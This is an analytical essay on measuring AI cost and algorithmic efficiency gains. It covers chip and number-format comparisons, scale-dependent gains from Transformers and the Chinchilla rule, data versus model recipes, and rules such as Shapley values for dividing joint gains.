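Comparisons that keep the model fixed can isolate other causes of a fall in cost. SemiAnalysis ran Kimi with the same serving program on the B200 chip and the older H200. The H200 has no circuits for 4-bit floating-point arithmetic, so it used INT4, an integer format in which the developer released the model's weights. The B200 used NVFP4, a 4-bit floating-point format. At the same speed per user, the cost per token on the H200 was 2.71 to 2.95 times the cost on the B200.

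The new chip alone contributed little of this. With INT4 on both chips, a token cost 1.00 to 1.20 times as much on the H200 as on the B200. The B200's peak speed in BF16 and FP8 is 2.27 times the H200's and an hour on it costs 1.38 times as much, so its peak speed per dollar is 1.64 times as high. Dividing a price fall by 1.64 would overstate the new chip's contribution, at least for this workload, which depends heavily on memory.

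Switching the B200 from INT4 to NVFP4 cut costs by a further factor of 2.45 to 2.74. But nearly all the NVFP4 runs spread the model over four chips, while the INT4 runs used eight, which requires more communication between chips. Only one pair of runs used the same number of chips (eight) and requests (four). In that pair, NVFP4 processed 532 tokens a second per chip and INT4 processed 447, a gain of only a factor of 1.19. Moving NVFP4 from eight chips to four raised the speed to 947 tokens a second per chip. Faster arithmetic may help more when the chips are busier, but part of the gain credited to the format clearly comes from using fewer chips.

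Results vary widely with the setup. Nishball and colleagues report that the best configuration of GB300 chips, which Nvidia sells in racks of 72, processed about 17 times as many tokens per chip as the best H100 configuration in FP8. The GB300 costs about 70% more per chip, so the gain per dollar was about tenfold. Using FP4 raised the per-chip ratio from 17 to 32.

Chip vendors publish similar comparisons, although they have an interest in reporting large gains. Nvidia's *Leading Inference Providers Achieve Lowest Token Cost With Open Source Models* reports that the company DeepInfra's cost of serving a large model fell from 20 cents per million tokens on Hopper chips to 10 cents on Blackwell, and then to 5 cents with the NVFP4 number format.

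Nvidia also reports a fivefold cost reduction from software alone. When OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, a million tokens cost $0.11 on a B200 that gave each user 100 tokens a second. Two months later the cost was $0.02 on the same chip. Throughput had risen from about 6,000 tokens a second per chip to 30,000.

An open benchmark run by SemiAnalysis showed slightly less than a doubling over this period. Nvidia attributes the rest to larger batches than the benchmark tested, a different division of the model among chips, and speculative decoding. In speculative decoding, a small model predicts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them together, so the large model reads its parameters from memory less often.

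Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Says Blackwell Software Optimizations Cut DeepSeek V4 Token Costs* reports a later Nvidia claim that token costs on the GB300 fell from around $0.30 to $0.06 in about a month.

| Change | Cost per token fell by a factor of | Source |
|---|---|---|
| H200 to B200, INT4 on both | 1.00–1.20 | SemiAnalysis |
| INT4 to NVFP4 on the B200, mostly with fewer chips | 2.45–2.74 | SemiAnalysis |
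| H100 to GB300, FP8 on both | about 10 | Nishball and colleagues |
| FP8 to FP4 on the GB300 | about 1.9 | Nishball and colleagues |
| Hopper to Blackwell at DeepInfra | 2 | Nvidia (vendor) |
| Adding NVFP4 at DeepInfra | 2 | Nvidia (vendor) |
| Two months of software work on the B200 | 5 | Nvidia (vendor) |
| One month of software work on the GB300 | up to 5 | Nvidia (vendor) |

Both comparisons start soon after a model's release, when engineers have had little time to adapt the software to it, so the software gains can't be read as annual rates. A fivefold gain every two months would compound to more than 15,000-fold in a year. Multiplying the gains from two successive models to get a 25-fold gain would leave out any fall in utilisation from one model to the next, as with successive training clusters.

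### The price cut for Claude Opus

In November 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. Opus 4 and 4.1, which came out earlier that year, had cost $15 and $75. Nishball and colleagues think Anthropic's margin on Opus tokens rose even though the price fell by two-thirds. They credit better software and the replacement of Hopper chips with Blackwell ones.

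If they are right, the cost of serving Opus fell more than threefold. They also estimate that Anthropic's gross margin on inference rose from 38% to over 70% in the first months of 2026, which would double the margin factor from 1.6 to 3.3. If the margin on Opus had grown as much at the time of the price cut, the cost of serving it would have fallen about sixfold. This is only an illustration, since the estimate covers a later period and all of Anthropic's models.

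The price cut alone does not establish its cause. Opus 4.5, a new model, may have been smaller than Opus 4.1, in which case part of the saving came from the model itself. The two could also have been the same size, with the threefold saving coming from better chips, formats and software. Or, contrary to the estimate, Anthropic may have accepted a lower margin to attract customers. To separate these explanations, an outsider would need to know how many parameters each version uses per token, which chips and number formats serve it, and how many tokens each chip processes.

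List prices also differ from what customers pay. Nishball and colleagues estimate that the later Opus 4.7 costs an average of $0.99 per million tokens when it works as an agent, though its list prices are still $5 and $25. Over 90% of the input in such work is text the system has recently processed and stored, which costs only $0.50 per million tokens. So the average price can fall just because customers use the model differently.

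### Why a serving gain is not a training gain

Multiplying growth in training compute by a gain in serving efficiency does not give effective compute, even if that gain is perfectly isolated, because many changes that make a model cheaper to run don't reduce the compute needed to train it, and some increase it.

The investment firm a16z noted in 2024 that developers were training small models on far more text than makes the best use of their training compute. Suppose a developer halves a model's parameters and reaches the same score by training on three times as much text. Each token then takes half as many operations to serve, but training compute rises by a factor of ½ × 3, or 1.5. An analyst who multiplied the twofold serving gain by the growth in training compute would record a rise in training efficiency even though it fell.

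| Change | Operations or time to serve a token | Training compute for the same score |
|---|---|---|
| Half the parameters, three times the text | Lower | 1.5 times higher |
| Distillation from a better teacher | Lower | Depends on how much of the teacher's training counts |
| Rounding the weights after training | Lower | Unchanged |
| Speculative decoding | Lower | Slightly higher, for the small model |
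| Using only part of the model for each token | Lower | Lower |

Some methods, such as the last one in the table, reduce the compute needed for both training and serving, but not necessarily by the same factor. Gundlach and colleagues note that the compute needed to serve a model grows roughly with the square root of its training compute, because developers increase model size and data together. If a better method reaches the same score with a third of the parameters and a third of the text, serving takes a third of the compute and training takes a ninth.

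Similar rates for serving and training are therefore weak evidence that the two rates measure the same progress. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for training falls 2.7-fold each year. By the square-root rule, that saving would make serving only 1.6 times cheaper each year. Other gains, such as distillation and serving software, would have to contribute a further factor of about 2 to reach the 3.2 that Gundlach and colleagues found. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) nevertheless treats the similar rates as agreement and gives the 3.2 half the weight in a pooled estimate of efficiency.

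A fall in price should instead be combined with growth in spending on serving. If customers spend three times as much and the price of tokens from models with a given score falls tenfold, they can buy 30 times as many of those tokens.

Reinforcement learning is a partial exception, because the model generates large amounts of text during training. Gundlach and colleagues note that the cost of this stage is plausibly tied to the cost of running a model on benchmarks. Suppose generating text takes 60% of a training run's chip-hours, and better serving software makes it three times faster. The run then needs 60% of the original chip-hours (20% for generating text and 40% for everything else), a gain of 1.67 times instead of 3. Because this gain is in chip-hour efficiency, it should be multiplied by growth in equivalent chip-hours, not by growth in training FLOP.

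## Gains that depend on scale or on data

An efficiency gain measured correctly in FLOP can still partly reflect growth in compute. Some methods give larger efficiency gains in larger training runs, so their measured advantage grows as developers scale up, even if the methods stay the same. Better training data raises a similar problem, because its value depends on the size of the run and on the task used to measure progress.

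### Two curves that diverge

The clearest example is the move from LSTMs to Transformers. An LSTM, the leading design for language models until about 2017, reads text one token at a time and carries a summary forward. A Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, uses attention to relate the tokens directly. The loss of both designs falls with training compute, roughly as a power law:

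L − E = A × C^(−α)

L is the loss, E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, and C is training compute. A and α are constants that differ between methods. On logarithmic axes, the law is a straight line with steepness α.

To find the efficiency gain, take a run that uses the newer method with compute C, and calculate how much compute the older method would need for the same loss. Dividing that amount by C gives:

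gain = (A_old / A_new)^(1/α_old) × C^(α_new/α_old − 1)

If the two lines are parallel, the exponent of C is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. If the newer method has the steeper line, the gain grows with compute.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* estimates a steepness of 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.089 for an early Transformer. With these values, the Transformer's gain over the LSTM grows as C^0.33, so it roughly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. If the Transformer needs 10 times less compute than the LSTM at one scale, it needs about 45 times less at a scale 100 times larger.

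Suppose a developer switches to Transformers and then makes its training runs 100 times larger without further changes to the method. Measured in LSTM FLOP, effective compute grows by a factor of 450, which is 100 from the larger runs times 4.5 from the Transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM. An analyst would record the 4.5 as algorithmic progress, although the algorithm stayed the same. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes imagines a similar case in which the Transformer's advantage grows tenfold between 2018 and 2025 only because runs get larger. That would look like algorithmic progress of about 1.4 times a year.

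The total of 450 is correct as long as the analyst measures effective compute in LSTM units. Making the run 100 times larger multiplies the Transformer's reducible loss, L − E, by 100^−0.089, or 0.66. Applying the LSTM's curve to the 450-fold increase in effective compute gives the same result, since 450^−0.067 is also 0.66. But an analyst who applies the Transformer's curve to the 450 gets 450^−0.089, or 0.58, and predicts too large an improvement, because this counts the Transformer's steeper curve twice, once in the efficiency gain and once in the prediction.

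The measured rate of progress therefore depends on which older method is used for comparison. The same paper considers a series of increasingly large Transformers with a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of the model for each token. Their efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, while their advantage over ordinary Transformers in runs of the same size stays at a factor of 2.

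### Which innovations made the difference

The paper is by an MIT team led by Hans Gundlach, who also led the study of falling prices. The team tries to explain the 22,000-fold saving in compute that Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate implies for language models between 2012 and 2023.

The team first ran ablations, experiments that remove or replace one component at a time. They started from a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and measured how much compute each variant needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

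| Change | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|
| Normalising data before each block instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent to adjust the parameters | 1.67 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding of token positions | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU as the activation function | 1.17 |
| Choice of learning-rate schedule | below 1.05 |

Multiplying these gains overstates their combined effect. Going from the LSTM to the modern Transformer cut the compute needed to reach this loss by a factor of 7.9, while the product of the separately measured gains is 21.7. For four changes made to the Transformer since 2017, the product is 3.55 and the measured combined gain is 1.33. Removing one part from a set designed to work together makes that part look more valuable than it was. The team compares an ablation to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it would probably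 run worse than in a Model T. An analyst who multiplies published ablation results can therefore overstate progress almost threefold, even if every result is correct.

The next experiments measured how the gains change with scale, using Transformers of up to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of up to 20.5 million. The switch from LSTMs to Transformers strongly affected how the gain grows with compute, but changes to the Transformer since 2017 had little effect on it. The modern Transformer had a steepness of 0.093, close to the early Transformer's 0.089.

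A second scale-dependent gain came from dividing compute better between model size and data. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI led by Jared Kaplan recommended putting most additional compute into larger models. Under their rule, a developer with ten times as much compute would train a model with 5.4 times as many parameters on 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that parameters and text should grow about equally, which means by a factor of roughly 3.2 each for the same increase in compute.

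The Gundlach team calculated the cost of following Kaplan's rule if the Chinchilla study's scaling law is correct. By their formula, switching to the Chinchilla rule saves a factor of only about 1.2 at 10²⁰ FLOP, but 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² and about 18 at 10²⁴. This may explain why the mistake lasted two years. As Byrnes points out, it cost little until training runs became very large, and finding it required many expensive runs. (The calculation assumes that developers actually followed Kaplan's rule, which is unclear for many models.)

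Extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the team's estimate of a typical notable model's compute in 2023, the gains are:

| Source of the gain | Factor | Share of the logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, using Kaplan's rule | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| All other innovations included | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the reconstructed gain. The factor of 2.6 combines the measured 1.33 with a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models, a figure the team took from other studies.

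The total is much smaller for a developer with little compute. At 10¹⁶ FLOP it may be only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement that Moore's law would bring in ten years. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* makes a similar comparison using an earlier version of the paper, which extrapolated to larger runs. With compute growing as it did from 2017 to 2025, efficiency improved 21,400-fold, doubling about every 7 months. With compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, it improved 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months, and almost all of that improvement came from the switch to Transformers.

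### Extrapolating from small models

The main weakness is that the experiments are small. Anson Ho of Epoch AI notes that the earlier version used runs of at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, and under 10¹⁷ for LSTMs, to draw conclusions about 10²³, which he calls "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude". The current version extrapolates only to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, but its largest models are so small that the gap is still about five orders of magnitude. The scale dependence seen in small runs might not hold in larger ones. If the two curves became parallel at 10¹⁹ FLOP, for example, the Transformer's advantage would stop growing there.

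The estimated total gain depends heavily on the slopes of the lines. In the study's sensitivity test, the difference in slope between the two designs is made 25% smaller or larger, while the lines keep their measured values at 10¹⁶ FLOP. The total gain then ranges from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The two scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain in every case, so their share is more certain than the total, provided the lines stay straight.

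The steepness of the LSTM's curve is also less certain than that of the Transformer's, because researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers, while few studies have tried to do the same for LSTMs. Better settings at each size might give LSTMs a steeper curve and shrink the gap. The team did test one alternative, an LSTM with two layers instead of one, but it performed worse at every size.

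Other estimates give the fitted curves some support over a shorter extrapolation. At 2017 compute levels, the curves put the Transformer's advantage at about 77-fold, compared with 60-fold in the analysis by Ho and colleagues. Another study estimated 20- to 50-fold at around 10¹⁹ FLOP.

A commenter on Byrnes's post also objected that the paper tests only six innovations while the field has produced more than 40, including newer attention designs, the Muon optimiser and several reinforcement learning methods. One of the paper's contributors replied that both the paper and the Epoch AI estimate it is meant to explain end in the first half of 2023, and that these innovations fall outside that period. This is a fair answer for the historical total, but it also means that the 88% can't be applied to progress since 2023, and it doesn't address the extrapolation.

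Ho also notes that capabilities have recently improved without much growth in training compute, which better data would explain more easily than scale-dependent methods.

The scale-dependent share may be higher than 88% even within the period. The team assumed that mixture-of-experts models give a twofold gain at every scale, but Forethought cites two studies in which the gain grows with compute. One estimates a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP and the other a 20-fold gain at only 10²⁰ FLOP. The estimates differ widely, but using 7 instead of 2 would raise the total gain to about 11,800-fold and the scale-dependent share to about 97%.

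A comment on the team's announcement of its results, *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, suggests why some studies find a smaller gain from mixture-of-experts models. These models need more text per active parameter (each parameter in use at a time) than ordinary Transformers do. The commenter reads one set of experiments as showing that using an eighth of the model at a time cuts compute by a factor of 3 but requires three times as much text per active parameter. A study that uses the same ratio of text to active parameters for both designs will therefore understate the gain.

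Small experiments can also miss a gain by measuring the wrong thing. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* had earlier divided innovations into those that depend on compute and those that don't. According to a comment on that essay, the only compute-dependent innovation it tested was multi-query attention, which did not reduce loss in a small model. But multi-query attention is meant to save memory when a model runs, and the experiment did not measure memory use.

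A commenter on Byrnes's post argued that a good statistical model should be able to separate the effect of time from that of compute, because Epoch AI's dataset contains models of many sizes from the same years. If later models are no better than earlier ones with the same compute, the estimate should show no progress. The commenter conceded that compute and time are so closely correlated in the data that the results are very noisy.

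### Judging a new method at the old scale

Forecasts of AI that improves itself depend on how fast methods would advance if compute stayed roughly fixed. An estimate from a period of rapid scaling can overstate this rate. Davidson gives an invented example in which a mixture-of-experts design reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 at 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer who adopts the design in small runs but measures its benefit only after scaling up will credit it with the full factor of 4, although without the extra compute the factor would have been only 1.1.

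The distortion is smaller between two successive models. In Davidson's example of a company that triples its training compute between 2025 and 2026, the new methods bring a gain of 3.3 at the 2026 scale and 2.5 at the 2025 scale. Researchers can calculate the 3.3 from the 2026 model and a scaling curve for the 2025 methods, but they need another training run or a scaling curve for the 2026 methods to calculate the 2.5. Davidson guesses that rumours of tenfold yearly gains at AI companies come from comparisons at the newer, larger scale.

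The gain of 3.3 is 1.33 times the gain of 2.5. This extra factor exists only because the company had both the new methods and the larger run, so it can't be attributed to either alone. In logarithmic terms, the yearly rate of algorithmic progress is about a third higher when measured at the 2026 scale than at the 2025 scale. These numbers are made up, so they don't show how large the bias really is.

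Davidson expects the bias to be small in practice because AI companies probably measure their progress every few months. Compute grows little in that time, so the old and new scales are almost the same. Once a method is part of the baseline, later growth in its advantage doesn't count as new progress.

The LSTM and Transformer curves allow a rough estimate of how much growth in scale inflates measured gains. Suppose a company triples its training compute, C, every year and finds a new method whose advantage grows as C^0.33. If the company compares methods after a year, the larger scale inflates the gain by a factor of 3^0.33, or about 1.4. After three months, compute has grown by a factor of only 1.3, which inflates the gain by about 1.1. Most methods probably depend less on scale than the Transformer did, so the bias would be smaller for them.

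This argument depends on how companies measure progress, and Davidson asks them to publish the data needed to check it. The argument doesn't help with public estimates that compare models many years apart, such as the one by Ho and colleagues.

Forethought argues that larger experiments also make scale-dependent methods easier to discover, an effect that frequent measurement would not remove. A method that saves 10% in a small test may be hard to distinguish from better tuning, but the same method could save a factor of 4 in a large run, which would be obvious. If compute stopped growing, researchers might find fewer such methods. Forethought adds that the effect on forecasts could go either way, since much larger runs in the future might reveal useful methods that nobody could find today.

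### Better data or better models

The Gundlach team trained all its models on the same collection of text, so its experiments provide little evidence about the gains from better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, varied both the data and the model recipe, which includes the architecture, optimiser and training settings. They chose a published recipe and a public dataset to represent each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models on combinations of the two with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP.

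The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, an open language model. The earliest dataset, OpenWebText, contains about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted. The latest, UltraFineWeb, draws on far more of the web and uses a trained classifier to select useful pages. Patel and Han could not compare losses because they were changing the training text, so they tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice.

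At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 from 2019 to 2025, and better model recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Together, they reduced it about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. Data accounted for about two thirds of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

Multiplying the two gains is only safe if they are largely independent, and the grid allows a test of this. Patel and Han found that adding one effect for the recipe and one for the dataset explains 88% of the variance in benchmark scores (unrelated to the 88% in the Gundlach team's results). Newer recipes were therefore useful even without newer data, and vice versa. The other 12% could reflect interactions or noise. The test is also indirect, because additive effects on benchmark scores correspond to multiplicative savings in compute only if scores rise steadily with the logarithm of compute.

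The factor of 12 may not hold for frontier models. Small models have little capacity, so they benefit most from careful selection of text. Patel and Han suggest that large models may learn more from a big collection of mixed quality than from many passes over a small, clean one. Forethought cites a supporting study in which filtering data helps at low compute but does harm once compute is high enough.

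A newer dataset's larger size is worth more in large training runs. At the common ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP needs about 6 billion tokens, which OpenWebText can supply. A run of 10²² FLOP needs about 180 billion, so it would have to repeat OpenWebText 20 times. The newer dataset's stricter filtering may be worth less in large runs, and the experiment cannot show which effect is stronger at the frontier.

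The Gundlach team cites a comparison at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP in which most older web datasets were within a factor of 3 of each other in efficiency. The gain from better data also depends on the task used to measure it. Byrnes argues that better data helps only slightly when researchers measure the loss on a fixed text, as Ho and colleagues did in 2024, and helps more on benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. If so, data explains less of the 2024 estimate than of estimates based on benchmarks.

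Ho's best guess of a tenfold yearly gain already includes better data, so multiplying it by a separate factor for data would count the same improvement twice. A factor for the quantity of text can also overlap with training compute, because training on more tokens takes more compute.

Patel and Han warn against concluding that model research mattered little. They think its main contribution was making larger amounts of compute usable at all. As runs grow, training can become unstable, memory can run out, and communication can become very slow. Better normalisation, mixture-of-experts designs and faster attention software let runs grow larger before hitting these problems.

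An efficiency ratio cannot fully express the contribution of research that makes more training compute usable. If a 2019 recipe becomes unstable at 10²⁵ FLOP, it may be unable to match a modern model with any amount of compute, which would leave the ratio undefined. In growth data, the benefit appears mostly as additional training compute. An analyst who credits model research with making that compute usable counts the benefit twice if they also multiply it by the full growth in compute.

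### Gains on successive tasks

Efficiency gains can also fail to compound because they apply to different tasks. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI scaling, compares this to a farm that grows ten times as many apples in one year, ten times as many oranges in the next and ten times as many pears in the third. If the farm started with equal amounts of each, it ends up with ten times as much fruit, not 1,000 times as much.

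The same applies to training. Suppose a developer spends equal amounts of compute on predicting text, on mathematics and on coding, and each year for three years finds a method that cuts the compute needed for a different one of the three to a third. Multiplying the yearly gains gives 27, but the developer still needs a third of the original compute to get the same results, so the overall gain is 3. The error arises even though each year's measurement is correct and includes no hardware gains.

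Nesov argues that many algorithmic gains matter only for the models and benchmarks of their time, whereas cheaper computing helps with whatever developers train next. Better data filtering may stop helping once models need more text than the filter leaves, and a technique that improves text prediction may matter less when models learn most of their useful skills through reinforcement learning. Nesov cites results suggesting that directly comparable improvements to the original Transformer, excluding mixture-of-experts designs, gave a total gain of about 5-fold in six years, or 1.3-fold a year.

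Another commenter replied that many improvements, including the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule, continued to help as models grew. The commenter also cited measured gains of about 4-fold a year on the same task, over periods of up to three years, as evidence that gains can compound for at least that long. Both commenters can be right, because some gains last and others do not. A series of yearly gains is most credible when all of them are measured on the same task and the last model still benefits from the earlier methods. Researchers often have to change tasks when a benchmark becomes too easy, which makes the series less credible unless they link the old and new benchmarks through models tested on both.

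## Rules for dividing a joint gain

The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with the size of the training run, so part of the gain requires both the better design and the extra compute. An analyst can measure the total gain correctly and still have no obvious way to divide this joint part between the two. Researchers use several rules for doing so, which can give very different shares for the same data.

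### Independent factors

Suppose a laboratory buys four times as many chips, raises utilisation by a factor of 1.25 and adopts a method that needs half the FLOP. If none of these gains depends on the others, effective compute grows by a factor of 4 × 1.25 × 2 = 10. Each factor's share of the growth is:

share = log(factor) / log(total)

In base 10, the logarithms are 0.60, 0.10 and 0.30, which add up to 1. Chips therefore account for 60% of the growth, utilisation for 10% and the method for 30%.

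These shares are exact and do not depend on the order of the changes, because the method doubles effective compute whether it comes before or after the new chips. The absolute amount that the method adds varies with the order. If effective compute starts at 1 unit, the method adds 1 unit when it comes first and 5 units when it comes last.

Banks have the same difficulty when they try to explain why a forecast was wrong. *Attributing Forecast Gaps to Component Models in Complex Model Suites* (Mei and Lin, 2026) gives the example of a model that predicts 16 sales at $2 each when the company makes 10 sales at $1, so the revenue forecast is $22 too high. Correcting the price first attributes $16 of the error to price and $6 to volume, while correcting the volume first attributes $10 to price and $12 to volume, so the order determines which error looks larger. On a logarithmic scale, price accounts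 for 60% of the error in either order, or about $13 of the $22.

For AI training, independence means that a new method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale.

### A gain that needs both factors

Suppose a laboratory tests all four combinations of old and new compute with old and new methods. More compute alone raises effective compute 4-fold, the new method alone raises it 1.1-fold, and the two together raise it 16-fold. The separate gains multiply to 4.4, and the remaining factor of 16 / 4.4, or about 3.6, appears only when the laboratory combines the two.

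If an analyst adds the compute first, compute gets a factor of 4 and the method gets the remaining 16 / 4 = 4. If the analyst adds the method first, the method gets 1.1 and compute gets 16 / 1.1, or about 14.5. The two factors multiply to the total gain of 16 in either order.

The numbers in this example are invented, but joint gains of this size do occur. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports experiments in which the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew by a factor of 3.7, from 7.9-fold at a reducible loss of 3.4 to 29-fold at 2.5. According to the fitted curve, the Transformer needed about 27 times more compute to reach the lower loss, so the invented example assumes a similar effect from a much smaller increase in compute. A new method can even be useless at the old scale. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an experiment in which Andrej Karpathy gave a small Vision Transformer,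 a modern image classifier, only as much compute as a 1989 network had used, and it performed poorly.

The usual way to avoid choosing an order is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the winnings of a group of players. It calculates what each player adds in every possible order and takes the average. Here the players are compute and the method, and there are only two orders. Averaging logarithms is the same as taking the geometric mean of the factors:

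method = √(1.1 × 4) = 2.1

compute = √(4 × 14.5) = 7.6

Each factor's credit is the gain it brings alone multiplied by an equal share of the joint gain, √3.6 or about 1.9. The product of the two credits is again 16.

| Order | Compute | Method | Method's share of the logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute first | 4 | 4 | 50% |
| Method first | 14.5 | 1.1 | 3% |
| Shapley average | 7.6 | 2.1 | 27% |

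Economists often use this split. *Measuring Energy-saving Technological Change* (2020) applies it to a problem much like that of effective compute, dividing output growth between inputs, such as energy, and technologies that produce more from those inputs. *Two Types of Tertiarization* (2026), a study of the growth of services in 76 economies, justifies the choice by noting that it is the only order-free split that treats the components symmetrically and adds up exactly to the observed change. Mei and Lin list two further properties. A factor that has no effect on the outcome gets no credit, and when two outcomes are added together, each factor's credit for the total is the sum of its credits for the two outcomes.

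These are conditions for a fair division and don't concern causes. The Shapley value gives equal weight to every order in which the improvements could be added, even if the laboratory bought its chips first or could never have developed the method on its old cluster.

The method's share also depends on the scale of measurement. It is 27% when gains are measured in logarithms of effective compute and 40% when they are measured in units of effective compute. In those units, the method adds 0.1 when it comes first and 12 when it comes last, an average of 6.05 of the 15 units gained.

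The division can also depend on how finely the analyst lists the factors. Suppose the 4-fold growth in compute consists of twice as many chips and a run twice as long, and the joint gain appears only when both are in place. If the analyst lists chips and run length separately, the method is one of three players and is credited with only a third of the joint gain's logarithm. Its factor falls from 2.1 to 1.7, although the laboratory has done nothing differently.

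### Shapley shares for real models

Ho and colleagues applied the Shapley value to their fitted scaling law to divide up the fall in predicted perplexity between pairs of language models. Perplexity measures a model's uncertainty about the next token and rises exponentially with the loss. The table combines their separate shares for more efficient use of parameters and more efficient use of data.

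| Pair of models | Larger model | More text | Better methods and data quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (2012) to LSTM (2016) | 13% | 47% | 41% |
| Recurrent network (2012) to GPT-3 | 49% | 32% | 19% |
| LSTM (2016) to Gopher | 63% | 22% | 15% |
| Transformer (2018) to GPT-2 | 49% | 46% | 5% |
| Transformer (2018) to Gopher | 56% | 31% | 13% |

(Gopher is a large DeepMind model from 2021. Some rows do not add up to 100% because of rounding.)

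Extrapolating the trends in the same study gives methods a larger share than the Shapley analysis does. Physical compute grew about a million-fold between 2014 and 2023, so the 22,000-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency accounts for 42% of the logarithmic growth in effective compute. The two calculations cover different periods and models, and they also divide different quantities, since the Shapley analysis divides the improvement in perplexity rather than the growth in effective compute. Ho and colleagues say that the Shapley analysis only weakly supports what the trends suggest.

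Their shares also can't show whether a method works better at a larger scale. The fitted law assumes that a year of progress saves the same proportion of compute in every run, so logarithms would divide the gain in effective compute exactly. Order matters only because the same saving lowers perplexity more for a poor model than for a good one. Calculating what methods contribute alone means using the law to predict how well old, small models would perform with new methods, and nobody trained most of these models. Ho and colleagues warn that recent innovations may bring little benefit in much smaller runs. If so, the methods' share includes some gains that also need more compute.

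For image classifiers, Erdil and Besiroglu found that better algorithms accounted for between 25% and 71% of the improvement, depending on which two models they compared. Epoch AI summarises the results as roughly 45% from compute, 45% from algorithms and 10% from data. The choice of scale mattered little here. When Erdil and Besiroglu repeated the analysis using the log-odds of a correct answer instead of accuracy, the share from algorithms changed by at most 1.4 percentage points.

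### Four rules and the questions they suit

The Shapley value is one of four rules an analyst might use. The table applies each of them to the 16-fold example.

| Rule | Compute | Method | Joint gain | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change one factor, hold the other at its old level | 4 | 1.1 | Left out | What would this change do alone? |
| Shapley average | 7.6 | 2.1 | Split equally | Who deserves credit? |
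| Separate interaction line | 4 | 1.1 | 3.6 | What happened? |
| Assign to the scarce input (here compute) | 14.5 | 1.1 | Given to compute | What would a compute cap stop? |

**Changing one factor at a time** is the simplest rule, and it matches how engineers test an innovation. The main objection is that the results do not multiply to the total when the factors interact. Adding each factor separately to the old laboratory gives results that multiply to 4.4, which is too low. An analyst can also start from the new laboratory and remove each factor separately. Removing the method divides the total gain by 4, and removing the compute divides it by 14.5. These multiply to 58, which is 3.6 times the true total because it includes the joint gain twice. This double-counting is easy to miss because each result is correct on its own.

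The problem disappears on a scale where the factors simply add. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, fitted such a model to 809 language models and their MMLU-Pro scores. They used log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between right and wrong answers. Meta's Llama 2 70B scored 30.2% after a correction for guessing, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scored 84.6%, a rise of 2.5 in log-odds. Changing one factor at a time gives these contributions:

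| Factor | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| More training compute | +2.9 |
| Progress shared by all developers | +0.7 |
| Differences between the companies | +0.3 |
| Features of the individual models | −1.3 |

The entries add up to 2.6 because of rounding. Compute alone accounts for more than the whole rise. If the rise were measured in percentage points, the order would matter again: shared progress would add about 16 points if it were counted first, starting from Llama 2's score, but only 11 if it were counted last, ending at GPT-4.5's score.

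In the additive model, the order in which factors are credited doesn't matter, but the results still depend on the accuracy of the inputs. OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's training compute, so Mertens and colleagues used an outside estimate of about 5,000 times Llama 2's. If the true figure were ten times lower, the contribution of compute would fall to about 2.1 and the contribution of the individual models would rise to about −0.5. The negative value may therefore reflect an error in the compute estimate more than an inefficient model.

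In the same study's Shapley analysis, compute explains only 32% of the differences in score among all 809 models, many of which are small and were released at about the same time. This figure does not conflict with the result for GPT-4.5, and it can't be used as compute's share of progress over time.

**Shapley averaging** suits a question about credit, such as when someone wants a single percentage for methods and has no reason to favour either factor. But the average doesn't show whether there was a joint gain. *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (2026), which discusses a similar problem in comparisons between groups, objects that a researcher may want to distinguish cases that the Shapley value treats alike. A method that always brings a 2.1-fold gain gets the same credit as one that brings a 1.1-fold gain in a small run and a 4-fold gain in a large one, though without the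 growth in compute the second method would bring only the 1.1-fold gain.

A **separate interaction line** avoids dividing the joint gain. Naszodi (2021), in *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think*, recommends this for the study of social change and compares a joint effect to a cup of instant coffee, which needs both powder and water. Crediting the pleasure of drinking it to whichever ingredient went in last would be arbitrary. For an outcome f that depends on two factors x and y, with 0 marking the start and 1 the end, the interaction is:

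f(x₁, y₁) − f(x₁, y₀) − f(x₀, y₁) + f(x₀, y₀)

If f is the logarithm of effective compute, this is log 16 − log 4 − log 1.1 + log 1, or log 3.6.

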